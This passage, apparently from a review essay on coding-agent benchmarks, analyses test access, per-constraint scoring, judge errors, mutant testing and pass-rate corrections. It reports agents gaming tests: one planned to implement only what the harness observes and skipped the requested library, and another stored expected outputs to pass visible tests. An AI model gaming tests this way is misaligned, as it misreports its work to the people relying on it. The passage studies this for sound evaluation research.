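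Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Even if no library built without access had a missing part, three affected runs distributed at random among the 18 would all fall in the access group about 27% of the time. The number of missing parts is more suggestive, since two of the GPT libraries built with access lacked three or four parts, and none of the libraries built without access lacked more than one.

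All three runs with missing parts also used the looser prompt. With the cautionary prompt, every library contained code for all four parts, and the only fault was that two GPT pages didn't use most of it.

Another difficulty is that access to the tests came with other changes to the prompts. Agents with access also received a copy of the React demonstration pages and had to build a page of their own before they could run the tests. An agent told to build such a page might have put the sorting code in it even without any test results. Ma and colleagues reply that a capable agent should know that a library needs a page to demonstrate it. This makes the setup reasonable, but it doesn't separate the effect of building a page from the effect of seeing test results. A fairer control would ask for a demonstration page in every condition and vary only the access to the tests.

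The looser prompt differs from the cautionary one in several ways. It drops the caution, some advice on writing Angular code, and a reminder that the React version is the specification, and it adds an instruction to fix failures and rerun the tests. The researchers acknowledge this and say their argument rests on comparing no access with access of either kind. Their data therefore can't show whether the caution kept Claude's pages connected to its libraries.

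The agents' working notes are some of the best evidence that the tests influenced the design. A GPT agent with the looser prompt planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked three of the four parts. A GPT agent without access wrote that it was aiming for "reusable pieces rather than a demo". These quotations are selected, but the first matches what the audit later found.

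In four of Claude's six runs with access to the tests, that access seems to have produced a better library, apart from the missing unit tests and publishing file. In those four runs, the page used the library for all four parts and passed all 222 tests, which no library built without access did.

Ma and colleagues defend the small sample by arguing that one well-controlled case can establish that a phenomenon exists. One case is enough to show that agents can pass the tests without delivering the requested library. But showing that feedback caused agents to neglect the library requires comparing groups, and the number of runs and the differences in setup affect how reliable that comparison is.

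### Evidence from other experiments

No published replication appears to exist as of early December 2026, but several related experiments compare results on visible and hidden tests.

The clearest example of visible tests leading to a worse program comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), in which agents built 30 systems from scratch. The visible tests covered individual features, and the hidden tests combined those features. In one run, an agent's C compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version just stored the expected outputs, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones. The search software running the agent kept the later version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

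Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Making more tests visible shrank the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 to 9 points for the database task but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler. All the agents had visible tests, so a gap alone doesn't show that they would have built better programs without those tests.

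Hiding the tests' code doesn't prevent the problem either. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had models write a test for each bug report, then revise any patch that failed it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revision made 22 more patches pass the visible test, but 14 of them failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the researchers withheld the test and told the model only whether its patch had passed, 14 revised patches passed the visible test and eight of those failed the hidden ones. Revision still resolved five more issues overall. Unlike Ma and colleagues' tests, all of which a correct table would pass, the visible tests in this study could be wrong.

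Visible examples can also help an agent meet requirements that the examples don't cover. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built other AI agents from written requirements, and the researchers graded the built agents on hidden cases. In 11 runs, the built agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged only 9.9 on the hidden ones. Yet in a comparison on two tasks, providing two visible cases instead of none raised the average hidden score from 0 to 34.3 on one task and from 4.2 to 33.5 on the other. Adding two more cases left the first task's score unchanged and lowered the second's to 15.2.

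Like the Copilot agents that relied on unit tests, agents without feedback often miss their own mistakes. In *FeatureArc* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues had agents extend a feature in stages without telling them whether each stage had passed. After a failed stage, the agents overlooked the earlier error about 95% of the time. Ma and colleagues claim more broadly that agents are not disposed to choose a suitable check without being asked, but this seems to vary by model. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its own demonstration program in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%.

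Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested separately several factors that changed together in the Microsoft experiment. They altered tests to contradict the task description, so any program that passed had to violate the description. On one set of SWE-bench tasks, letting agents see failures and resubmit raised the average rate of such passes from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests cut the rate almost to zero, although that is partly because an agent can't easily guess a wrong answer it has never seen.

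Prompt wording also mattered. Strict instructions to stop and report faulty tests lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on contest problems, but stricter wording lowered it only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks. An agent in that experiment had to choose between the description and the tests, whereas a Copilot agent could have satisfied both. Still, effects this large make it risky to attribute the missing libraries to test access when the prompts also differed.

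Results can also vary widely between identical runs. In *AgentSWE*, one agent scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on three attempts at the same task. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) had agents improve a program using one set of Quran-recitation data, then measured its error on another. The error was higher on the new data by 0.079 in one Codex run and 0.543 in the other. With only three runs per agent in each condition, Ma and colleagues' experiment can't reliably show whether GPT is more prone than Claude to bypass a library, or how much the caution in the prompt helped.

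## Benchmarks that check each stated requirement

Ma and colleagues found the missing libraries only because they audited the agents' code. Several newer benchmarks include this kind of audit in their scoring. They give each task a list of explicit constraints, check each one separately, and report the results alongside a measure of whether the program works.

*CIFE* and *SWE-IF* (first titled *Vibe Checker*) cover short Python programs. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents working in whole repositories, where a constraint can also cover how the agent works, such as requiring it to reproduce a bug before fixing it.

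| | *CIFE* | *SWE-IF* | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000, from four existing datasets | 2,195, from the benchmarks BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench | 358, from 23 repositories |
| Constraints per task | about 7 | up to 5 | about 8 |
| Source of the constraints | some from the original prompts, others written by GPT-4o-mini | 30 instructions, mostly rules from Ruff, a program that checks Python style; a model picks those that suit the task | written by a model, following 78 types of request found in developers' messages to coding agents |
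| Checking method | GPT-4o-mini as judge | automatic inspection of the code | rules applied to the code changes and the record of commands, plus a model as judge |
| Tested | 14 models | 31 models | 10 models in 19 set-ups |

### One prompt through a scorer

*SWE-IF* illustrates its method with a prompt for a function `fib(n)` that returns the n-th Fibonacci number, and a constraint to use a `for` loop. Suppose the prompt also includes two instructions from the benchmark's actual list: no function may have more than two branches, and no line may be longer than 79 characters. A model might answer with this:

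```python
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

The function passes the tests, which call it on a few small numbers. The scorer then checks the code itself. A syntax-tree check, like the one for regular expressions in MBPP, finds no `for` loop. Ruff counts one branch, the `if`, and finds no long lines. The program meets two of the three constraints.

*SWE-IF* reports the average share of instructions that a model's programs follow, and a stricter score that counts a task only if the program follows all of them. Here is how three other answers would compare:

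| Program | Tests | Constraints met, according to the checks | Does what the prompt asks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recursive function above | passes | 2 of 3 | no |
| A correct `for` loop | passes | 3 of 3 | yes |
| A `for` loop that stops one number too soon | fails | 3 of 3 | no |
| The recursive function with an empty `for` loop added | passes | 3 of 3 | no |

Three of the four programs pass the tests, and three pass every constraint check. Only two do both, and one of those violates the loop constraint in a way the check doesn't detect.

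The share of programs that pass the tests and the share that meet every constraint don't determine the share that do both. If the first two shares are p and q, the share that do both lies between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. When p and q are both 75%, it can be anywhere from 50% to 75%. When p is greater than q, at least a share p − q of programs pass the tests but break a constraint.

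### How many passing programs break a constraint?

*SWE-IF* doesn't report how many programs do both, but these limits are still informative. The table below applies them to *SWE-IF*'s results with five instructions in one prompt, and to two setups that Zhu and colleagues tested. Cline and OpenCode are open-source programs that let a model read files, edit code and run commands.

| Model | Tasks | Passes the tests | Meets every constraint | Does both |
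|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *SWE-IF*, contest problems | 83% | 30% | 13–30% |
| GPT-5 | *SWE-IF*, contest problems | 67% | 41% | 8–41% |
| Claude 4 Opus | *SWE-IF*, practical tasks | 52% | 47% | 0–47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with Cline | Zhu and colleagues | 44% | 19% | 0–19% |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenCode | Zhu and colleagues | 36% | 12% | 5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro must have passed the tests while breaking an instruction on at least 54% of the contest problems, or nearly two-thirds of those it passed. For Claude 4 Opus on practical tasks, the two rates imply a minimum of only 5%.

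The last row has an exact figure because Zhu and colleagues also report, for 18 of their 19 set-ups, how often the successful runs met every item on the checklist. GPT-5.4 with OpenCode did best. It met every item in 13.8% of its successful runs, which works out to 18 of the 358 tasks. It therefore passed the tests but broke at least one constraint on 31% of tasks, whereas the separate rates only show that the figure is at least 25%. Claude Opus 4.8 is the one set-up without this breakdown, so we know only that its gap is at least 24.6 points.

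*CIFE* runs no tests, so it has no such gap to report. GPT-4o-mini reads each program and labels it completely correct, partially correct or wrong. By its judgement, o3-mini wrote completely correct programs that also met every constraint on 72% of tasks, and GPT-4o on 48%. The results don't include the share of correct programs by itself. They do show the opposite problem: 66% of GPT-4o's programs met every constraint, so about 18% met them all without being completely correct. (The paper's abstract puts the rate at which strong models meet every constraint at 39% to 66%, but its results table has o3-mini at 84%.)

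A score that requires every constraint to hold drops quickly as constraints are added, even if each one is no harder than before. In *CIFE*, GPT-4o met 92% of individual constraints. If its failures were independent, it would meet all of a typical list of seven about 58% of the time, not far from the actual 66%. For Claude 4 Opus on the practical tasks in *SWE-IF*, the same calculation with five instructions predicts 46%, and the actual rate was 47%. Models therefore break individual constraints often enough to account for the low scores, even if they have no special difficulty combining constraints.

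A broken constraint can also be minor. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, omitting a command from the final report counts against an agent as much as breaking an interface that other programs rely on. Agents did worst on reporting constraints, meeting 41% of them on average. They met 72% of dependency constraints, though the benchmark contains only 49 of those.

### Are the constraints artificial?

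A model's failure to follow a request that nobody would make is weak evidence of how useful the model is. The three benchmarks differ in how well they address this objection.

*CIFE* is the most exposed, because GPT-4o-mini invented many of its constraints. Human experts rated a sample of the constraints highly for relevance (4.92 out of 5), objectivity, and making only one demand at a time, but they weren't asked whether a developer would want them. In the paper's main example, a user wants a program that manages a shop's inventory, and the final list of constraints includes an added instruction to "implement input validation to prevent injection attacks and ensure data integrity". This instruction combines two aims and doesn't specify what counts as enough validation, so the judge has to decide.

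*SWE-IF* takes its rules from Ruff, a tool that programmers use, but its settings can be unusually strict. Its default limit is two branches per function, while Ruff's is 12. *SWE-IF* also excludes any instruction that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time with no loss of correctness. Because the instructions were chosen for their difficulty, scores are probably lower than they would be for everyday requests.

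Zhu and colleagues have the best evidence that their constraints are realistic. Five senior engineers independently reviewed the constraints for 50 tasks and judged 96% to be something a senior engineer might plausibly ask for, 94% consistent with the repository, and 94% feasible. A single infeasible constraint prevents a perfect score on its task. If the infeasible 6% were spread at random, about 39% of tasks would contain at least one, and even a flawless agent could get full marks on only 61%. The best agent got full marks on 19%, so infeasible constraints can't explain most of the failures.

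One of the benchmark's scoring rules also makes a perfect score impossible in some cases. Some instructions conflict on purpose and specify which should take priority. An agent that correctly follows the higher-priority instruction passes the item about priority but is still marked as breaking the other one.

### Do extra constraints make the code worse?

In *SWE-IF*, adding five instructions to the prompt lowered the average pass@1 by about 6% of its original value. When the model instead received the instructions one at a time and revised its program after each, the fall on practical tasks was 9%. Claude 4 Opus did slightly better on the practical tasks with all five instructions in one prompt than with none, although the paper's introduction states that every model got worse.

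The difficulty filter may also exaggerate this loss, because it kept easy instructions that lowered pass@1. Some of the failures may also be false fails. One instruction is to use `pathlib`, a newer way of handling files, instead of Python's `open`. Some tests replace `open` with a fake so that they don't need a real file. A program that follows the instruction bypasses the fake, looks for a file that doesn't exist, and fails. The researchers advise against using the instruction with code that calls `open`. Only 2% of the constraints in the practical tasks concern libraries, so this conflict can't account for much of the average loss.

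Zhu and colleagues found that adding constraints raised the share of tasks completed by an average of only 0.7 points across 14 set-ups, with individual changes from −4.1 to +4.5 points. An agent can complete a task while ignoring the constraints, so this result doesn't show that they were easy to satisfy.

A lower pass rate isn't necessarily a reason to leave constraints out. For someone who needs code that works and follows the team's rules, a score that requires both is more useful. But the benchmark author has to make sure that a solution can do both, ideally by writing one that meets every constraint and running it against the tests. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't prove that all of a task's constraints can be met at once.

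### Mistakes by the checkers

Two of the benchmarks used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between their model judges and people. Kappa corrects for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Comparison | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa among the people |
|---|---|---|
| *CIFE*, whether a program meets a constraint | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Zhu and colleagues, all sampled items | 0.78 | 0.83 |
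| The same, items that a simple rule could check | 0.86 | not reported |
| The same, items about order or priority | 0.69 | not reported |

The judge in *CIFE* agreed with two professional developers about as well as they agreed with each other, but that comparison covers only the listed constraints, and a list can be incomplete. The paper's opening illustration is a prompt for a user-registration service that must return status code 201 and the new user's ID on success, and 409 for a duplicate. The program does neither, yet the checklist beside it omits both requirements and lists four others, two met and two broken. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a judge could be right about every listed item and still miss a violation of the prompt.

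In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the judge gave the same verdict as the majority of five engineers on 89.4% of 480 items. When it disagreed with them, it was usually too lenient. In 41% of the disagreements, it accepted work that met only part of a constraint. In 27%, it accepted steps in the wrong order, and in 19% it gave credit for something the agent had only promised to do. The published compliance rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

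Small error rates add up when one mistake can change the result for a whole task. If the judge disagreed with people independently on 10.6% of items, it would agree with them on every item of a ten-item checklist only about a third of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because simple rules handle many of the items and mistakes may cluster in the same tasks. But the share of tasks that pass every item is still much less reliable than the 89.4% agreement rate suggests.

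*SWE-IF* uses Ruff, which is more consistent than a model judge because it returns the same result every time. The paper doesn't report how often those results match a person's judgment, but it does compare the models' scores with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A mixture of the test score and the instruction score matched the ratings on coding questions better than either did alone. For contest problems, the test score was a better predictor than the instruction score. This is evidence that people care about more than passing tests, but it doesn't show that each automatic check is accurate.

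### Security requirements that the tests penalise or ignore

Adding requirements to an existing benchmark can make it wrongly fail good code. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, took two benchmarks whose prompts don't state their security requirements and gave the models relevant requirements from a security manual before they wrote code.

One of the benchmarks, BaxBench, asks for the server side of a web application, runs functional tests on it, then attacks it with real exploits. With the ordinary prompts, 26 of Claude Opus 4.5's 28 programs passed the functional tests, and 17 of those (65%) resisted every exploit. With the added requirements, only 21 passed the functional tests, but 18 of those (86%) resisted every exploit.

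Six tasks that the model had passed with the ordinary prompt now failed. Two of the failures were plain programming errors. In the other four, the code was stricter than the tests expected. One of these tasks was a login service whose published interface lists two fields, an email address and a password. The added requirements told the model to reject unknown fields, and it did. The functional test, however, logs in with a third field, the user's name:

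| Program | Login with email and password | The test's login, which adds a name | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | accepts | accepts | pass |
| With the added requirement | accepts | rejects, as instructed | fail |

One of the security tests logs in the same way, so the stricter program never got a security result either. In another case, a program failed because it required passwords of at least eight characters and the test used "pass1".

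Farinha later replaced such values with ones that follow published guidance. In separate runs where a coding agent wrote the programs, the number that were both correct and secure rose from 15 to 20 out of 28 with one web framework, and from 16 to 19 with another. These increases support the idea that the tests were rejecting good code, although Farinha designed the new values after seeing the results.

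Other security measures did not affect the score because BaxBench checks for only one to four weaknesses per task. Of the 28 programs written with the requirements, 16 limited a user's requests or resource use, and five locked an account after repeated failed logins. None of the programs from the ordinary prompts did either of these things. Farinha found the measures by searching the text of the programs, which shows that the code was present but not that it worked.

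In the second benchmark, DualGauge, the model judge passed two programs even though a test had exposed a difference between them. The task was to compute Fibonacci numbers and guard against endless loops. On a test for the 10¹⁵th number, the program written with the security requirements refused within a fifth of a second, while the other ran until the software stopped it after a minute. On two other tasks, the judge passed every security test for code that had not run at all.

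The study has 28 tasks from one benchmark and 59 from the other, with one program per task in each condition. Farinha also wrote the security manual and was the only person to classify the failures. Neither benchmark was presented as testing these requirements, so the results don't mean that the original scores were wrong. They do show that anyone who adds a requirement to a prompt also has to check that the old tests allow the new behaviour, and add a test for it.

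General quality scores don't check whether code meets each requirement in the prompt. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores security by counting the serious issues that an automatic scanner finds, whatever the prompt asked for. That count might be the same whether or not the code includes an account lockout that the user requested.

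### A trivial program as a first check

The simplest way to find tests that enforce nothing is to run them on a program that does nothing useful. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) did this in *ProgramBench*, a benchmark in which agents rebuild 200 existing programs, including the database SQLite, from the finished program and its documentation. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests by running each original program and recording its behavior, and it tried to cover as many lines of code as possible.

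High coverage doesn't guarantee strong assertions, so Yang and colleagues added an automatic check of the assertions. It flagged tests that checked only whether the program exited normally, searched the output for a very short string, or accepted any of several outcomes. The agent then had to revise the flagged tests.

A trivially wrong program passed an average of 18.5% of a task's tests without this check and 3.7% with it. For a task with 770 tests, the benchmark's median, that is a drop from about 142 passed tests to 28. Yang and colleagues then deleted the remaining tests that a trivial program could pass, which affected 24 tasks.

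These free passes matter most for scores that give partial credit. If a program has to pass every test to count as correct, a few empty tests do no harm as long as other tests cover the same requirements. Running a trivial program can't show whether those other tests exist, because it breaks nearly every requirement at once and a single good test is enough to reject it. Dan and colleagues' check that an empty patch fails every SWE-bench Pro task has the same limitation.

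### Breaking one requirement at a time

To find out whether a test suite enforces a requirement, someone has to write a program that breaks only that requirement. If the program passes, no test enforces the requirement.

The sorting task from HumanEval that forbids changing the original list shows how this works. It has three main requirements, so it needs three mutants:

| Requirement | Mutant | Tests that compare returned values |
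|---|---|---|
| Ascending order if the first and last numbers have an odd sum | always sorts in descending order | can reject it |
| Descending order if the sum is even | always sorts in ascending order | can reject it |
| Leave the original list unchanged | sorts the original list and returns it | always accept it |

The third mutant reveals the gap, whereas a trivial program that returned nothing would have failed the tests and made the suite look sound. The method also works for structural constraints. The bubble sort is a mutant that violates "use merge sort" but passes every output test, so the author can use it to test any code checker they add. In the Fibonacci example, the recursive function with an empty loop likewise tests the checker, and it shows that checking for a `for` loop is too weak.

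Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, use such mutants on a large scale to measure how well coding agents write tests. Their benchmark has 165 command-line applications, taken from ProgramBench, with an average of 74 mutants each. They built it in three steps:

1. A coding agent wrote a detailed specification of each application from its existing tests, so that every requirement in the specification had a test.
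2. Agents changed the application's code to create mutants, each meant to break one requirement and fail one chosen test. The researchers discarded a mutant if it passed that test, or if it failed more than 20% of the others.
3. Other agents wrote programs and tests from the specification. When these failed because the specification was unclear or wrong, an agent corrected it, and the cycle repeated.

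In the finished benchmark, 73% of the mutants fail exactly one test in the reference suite, which typically has several hundred. The wrong contest submissions in TC-Bench, by contrast, were not designed to isolate one requirement.

### Agents write valid tests that miss faults

Egashira and colleagues gave six agents the specifications, but not the applications, and had them write complete test suites. They also had the agents build the applications from the same specifications.

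| Model | Mutants rejected | Tests that the real application passes | Reference tests that the agent's own application passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

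The stronger agents evidently understood the specifications. Over 90% of Claude Opus 5's tests were valid, and its own applications passed over 90% of the reference tests, but its test suites missed nearly half of the mutants. Uncertainty about the right output was not the main obstacle, since being able to run the real application raised the share of mutants that GPT-5.6 Sol rejected only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

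Some of the suites were too small. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contained, while Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer. The content of the tests also mattered. One application, a code search tool, must accept several files at once, and a mutant ignored every file after the first. Claude Opus 5 tested it with two files and caught the fault, but GPT-5.6 Sol used only one.

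In another case, both models missed a mutant that produced a setup script for the wrong command shell. Claude Opus 5's test requested the right kind of script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, which is enough to reject a trivial program but not a script for the wrong shell.

Combining tests from different models helped only a little. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 54% of all 12,130 mutants, and adding the tests from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%.

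These figures don't mean that agents' tests would miss nearly half of all ordinary bugs, because Egashira and colleagues deliberately favoured mutants that few reference tests reject, and many real mistakes break several things at once. The reference suites reject every mutant by design, so their perfect score doesn't show that they cover every requirement.

The results suggest that benchmark authors who have a model write their tests still risk getting a suite that is valid and large but weak. Running the suite on the reference solution won't reveal the gaps. Running it on mutants made for each requirement would, but agents seldom make such mutants unprompted. Claude Opus 5 appeared to try making them in 33 of the 165 applications, more often than any other model the researchers examined for this behavior.

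The quality of the written requirements matters even more. Egashira and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write tests for 30 applications from their developers' extensive documentation instead of the detailed specification. It wrote 40% fewer tests, and the share of mutants that the tests rejected fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Most coding benchmarks have prompts far shorter than these specifications, so an agent that writes tests from the prompt alone would probably leave many requirements unchecked.

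## What a pass rate shows once wrong passes and wrong failures are counted

Even a careful test suite passes some wrong programs and fails some correct ones. If researchers measure how often each error happens, they can use the pass rate to estimate the share of programs that are correct. That estimate may be lower or higher than the pass rate.

### Correcting the pass rate

Let p be the pass rate and c the share of programs that are truly correct. Let a be the chance that a wrong program passes, and b the chance that a correct program fails. The passing programs are the correct ones that the tests accept plus the wrong ones that they also accept:

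p = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a

Rearranging gives p − a = c(1 − a − b), and so

c = (p − a) / (1 − a − b).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common something is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade answers.

Suppose 80% of a model's programs pass and a is 0.19. The table shows the results for 1,000 programs under two values of b.

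| | No correct program fails (b = 0) | One in ten fails (b = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 753 | 859 |
| Correct programs that pass | 753 | 773 |
| Wrong programs | 247 | 141 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 47 | 27 |
| All passing programs | 800 | 800 |

The same score is about five points above the share of correct programs in one case and about six points below it in the other. The two errors cancel when b is just under 0.05.

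Correcting a score for only one kind of error can therefore make it less accurate. If b is really 0.10, the true share is 86% and the uncorrected score is six points too low. A researcher who measures only wrong passes and assumes that b is zero will adjust the score to 75%, which is 11 points too low.

### Wrong programs that pass and passes that are wrong

The value 0.19 comes from the adversarial check on MBPP, in which the model passed the original assertions on 33 of 50 problems and the harder ones on 29. If the harder assertions are right, the model failed to solve 21 problems but passed the original assertions on four of them, so a is 4/21, or 0.19. The 12% that Austin and colleagues report is 4/33, the share of passes that were wrong.

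The correct input to the formula is 19%, the share of incorrect programs that passed. Using 12%, the share of passes that were wrong, would put the share of solved problems at 61% instead of the 58% found with the harder assertions. Someone who knows only the 12% can instead multiply the 66% pass rate by 88%, the share of passes that were right, which gives 58%. This assumes that no correct program failed.

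The two rates can be much further apart. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the strengthened SWE-ABS tests reject 17.7% of the median leading agent's passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, an agent that passes 78% of tasks would pass 14% of all tasks wrongly and solve 64%. The original tests would then have accepted 14 of every 36 wrong patches, so *a* would be about 39%.

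As models improve, the share of passing programs that are wrong can fall while the share of wrong programs that pass rises. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that programs that passed HumanEval's original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used their released programs to calculate the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests, using HumanEval+ to judge correctness. This share rose with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

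A weak model's wrong programs can pass the tests less often than a strong model's and still make up a larger share of its passes, because the weak model writes many more wrong programs. Most of them are too broken to pass anything. Suppose 10% of a weak model's programs are correct and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass (a = 1.5%). About 12% of its passes are then wrong. For a strong model with 85% of its programs correct and an a of 31%, only about 5% of passes are wrong.

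Some of GPT-4o's 31% may also come from extended tests that reject programs based on a reasonable reading of an unclear prompt. A strong model writes few plainly wrong programs, so such programs can make up a larger share of its supposed errors. Stroebl and colleagues expected ambiguity to affect weak and strong models similarly but didn't test this.

### Small samples and the wrong unit

Four passes among 21 incorrect solutions are weak evidence about a, the share of incorrect solutions that pass the tests. The 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 5% to 42%. If the pass rate is 80% and no correct solutions fail, that interval puts c, the share of solutions that are correct, between 66% and 79%.

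The MBPP figures also count problems, each with 80 samples, rather than single programs, so *a* is the chance that at least one wrong program passed on a problem the model never solved correctly. Those 21 problems had 1,680 samples in total. The rate per program would be about 0.2% if one sample passed on each of the four falsely solved problems, and 19% if all 80 did.

The largest model solved 59.6% of MBPP's test problems when a problem counted as solved if any of 80 samples passed, but only about 17% of its individual samples passed. An error rate measured per problem therefore can't be used to correct a pass@1 score, which is measured per sample.

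### Finding out how often correct programs fail

To estimate b, the share of correct programs that the tests reject, researchers need programs they already know to be correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that test suites written by language models rejected 58% to 92% of correct programs. Keeping only the suites that accepted known solutions cut that share to 5% or less, and the remaining suites still rejected 83% to 100% of wrong programs.

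Published figures for other benchmarks are hard to compare because they count different things:

- *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran CodeContests' tests on solutions listed as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one such solution failed. This doesn't make b 29%, because most correct solutions to those problems may have passed.
- The same researchers found that 11.3% of problems in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same patch.
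- *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole codebases, had a model judge attribute each failure to the model or the task. Ignoring the failures blamed on the task would turn 16 of 744 attempts (2.2%) from failures into passes.

Wrong failures are easy to mistake for a model's errors. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults that the researchers found in their own grading while building a benchmark suite for reviving old software. Of these, 24 rejected good work and two accepted bad work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

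The correction also becomes unreliable as a + b approaches 1, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes for model judges. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, the denominator is 0.3, so an error of three points in the pass rate changes the estimate of c by ten points. Poorly measured error rates can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studied film and product recommendations. One of its two error rates for a film catalogue was based on three examples, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

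### When no test checks the constraint

The formula is undefined for a structural constraint that the tests don't enforce. Suppose every program sorts correctly, but only merge sorts count as correct. All the programs pass, including any bubble sorts, so a is 1 and b is 0. The pass rate is also 1, so the formula gives 0/0.

Now suppose that 80% of all the model's programs pass, and that the tests accept exactly the programs that sort correctly. The share that both sort correctly and use merge sort could be anywhere from zero, if no passing program uses merge sort, to 80%, if they all do. In general, if the pass rate is p, the share that meets both requirements could be anywhere from 0 to p until someone measures compliance with the untested one.

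Reading a sample of the passing programs narrows this range. If 35 of 50 randomly chosen passes are merge sorts, the best estimate of the joint rate is 70% of 80%, or 56%, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 66%. Zhu and colleagues checked tests and constraints on the same runs, so they could report a joint rate of 5% for GPT-5.4 with OpenCode, which had a pass rate of 36%.

Multiplying the pass rate by a separately measured compliance rate is risky because the two may be related. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow naming, length and comment rules on HumanEval. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones broke these rules more often than correct programs did.

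When the range is wide, the score doesn't measure the ability, so a model that scores poorly may still have it. One task in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* involved a program for solving partial differential equations, but an agent could pass without writing a real solver. The three strongest models wrote one anyway, in 477 to 1,560 lines of code. The researchers learned this by reading the code, and they don't treat the scores as evidence that the models can write solvers.

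### Repeated sampling magnifies false passes

Under pass@k, a single false pass is enough to count a task as solved. If a model can't solve a task but each attempt has a 2% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

If the false-pass rate averages 2% over many unsolvable tasks, a model that draws 100 independent samples per task falsely solves at most 87% of them. It reaches 87% when the rate is 2% on every task. If wrong programs instead always pass on one task in fifty and never on the others, the average is still 2%, but the model falsely solves only 2% of the tasks however many samples it draws. MBPP's task 11 is close to the second case, since every sampled program contained the same mistake and passed.

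Differences in difficulty between tasks can have a large effect on how many a model solves at least once in repeated tries. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves maths problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

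On tasks the model can sometimes solve, extra samples also produce correct programs, as they did for ChatGPT on HumanEval+, and counting the task as passed is then correct. But a user still has to choose one of the passing programs, and more samples don't make that program more likely to be correct.

Iyengar derives an exact formula for this case. Let c, a, b and p now describe a single task, and suppose the user draws N independent samples and picks at random from those that pass. The chance of ending up with a correct program is

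[c(1 − b) / p] × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ].

The second bracket is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of passes that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. Here are the results for a task with c = 0.10, a = 0.05 and b = 0:

| Samples | At least one passes | At least one is correct | The chosen program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 10% | 10% |
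| 10 | 79% | 65% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 69% |

A benchmark that reports pass@100 would record near-certain success on this task, yet the user would get a wrong program 31% of the time.

Stroebl and colleagues show that this limit can prevent a weak model from catching up with a strong one. They drew at least 200 samples per HumanEval task from most of their models and counted a program as correct if it passed the extended tests. For several weaker models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so drawing more samples and filtering them with the original tests could not close the gap.

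Over a whole benchmark, later passes are also less trustworthy than early ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model is correct 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs and every correct one. Working through their equations gives these figures for a user who stops at the first pass:

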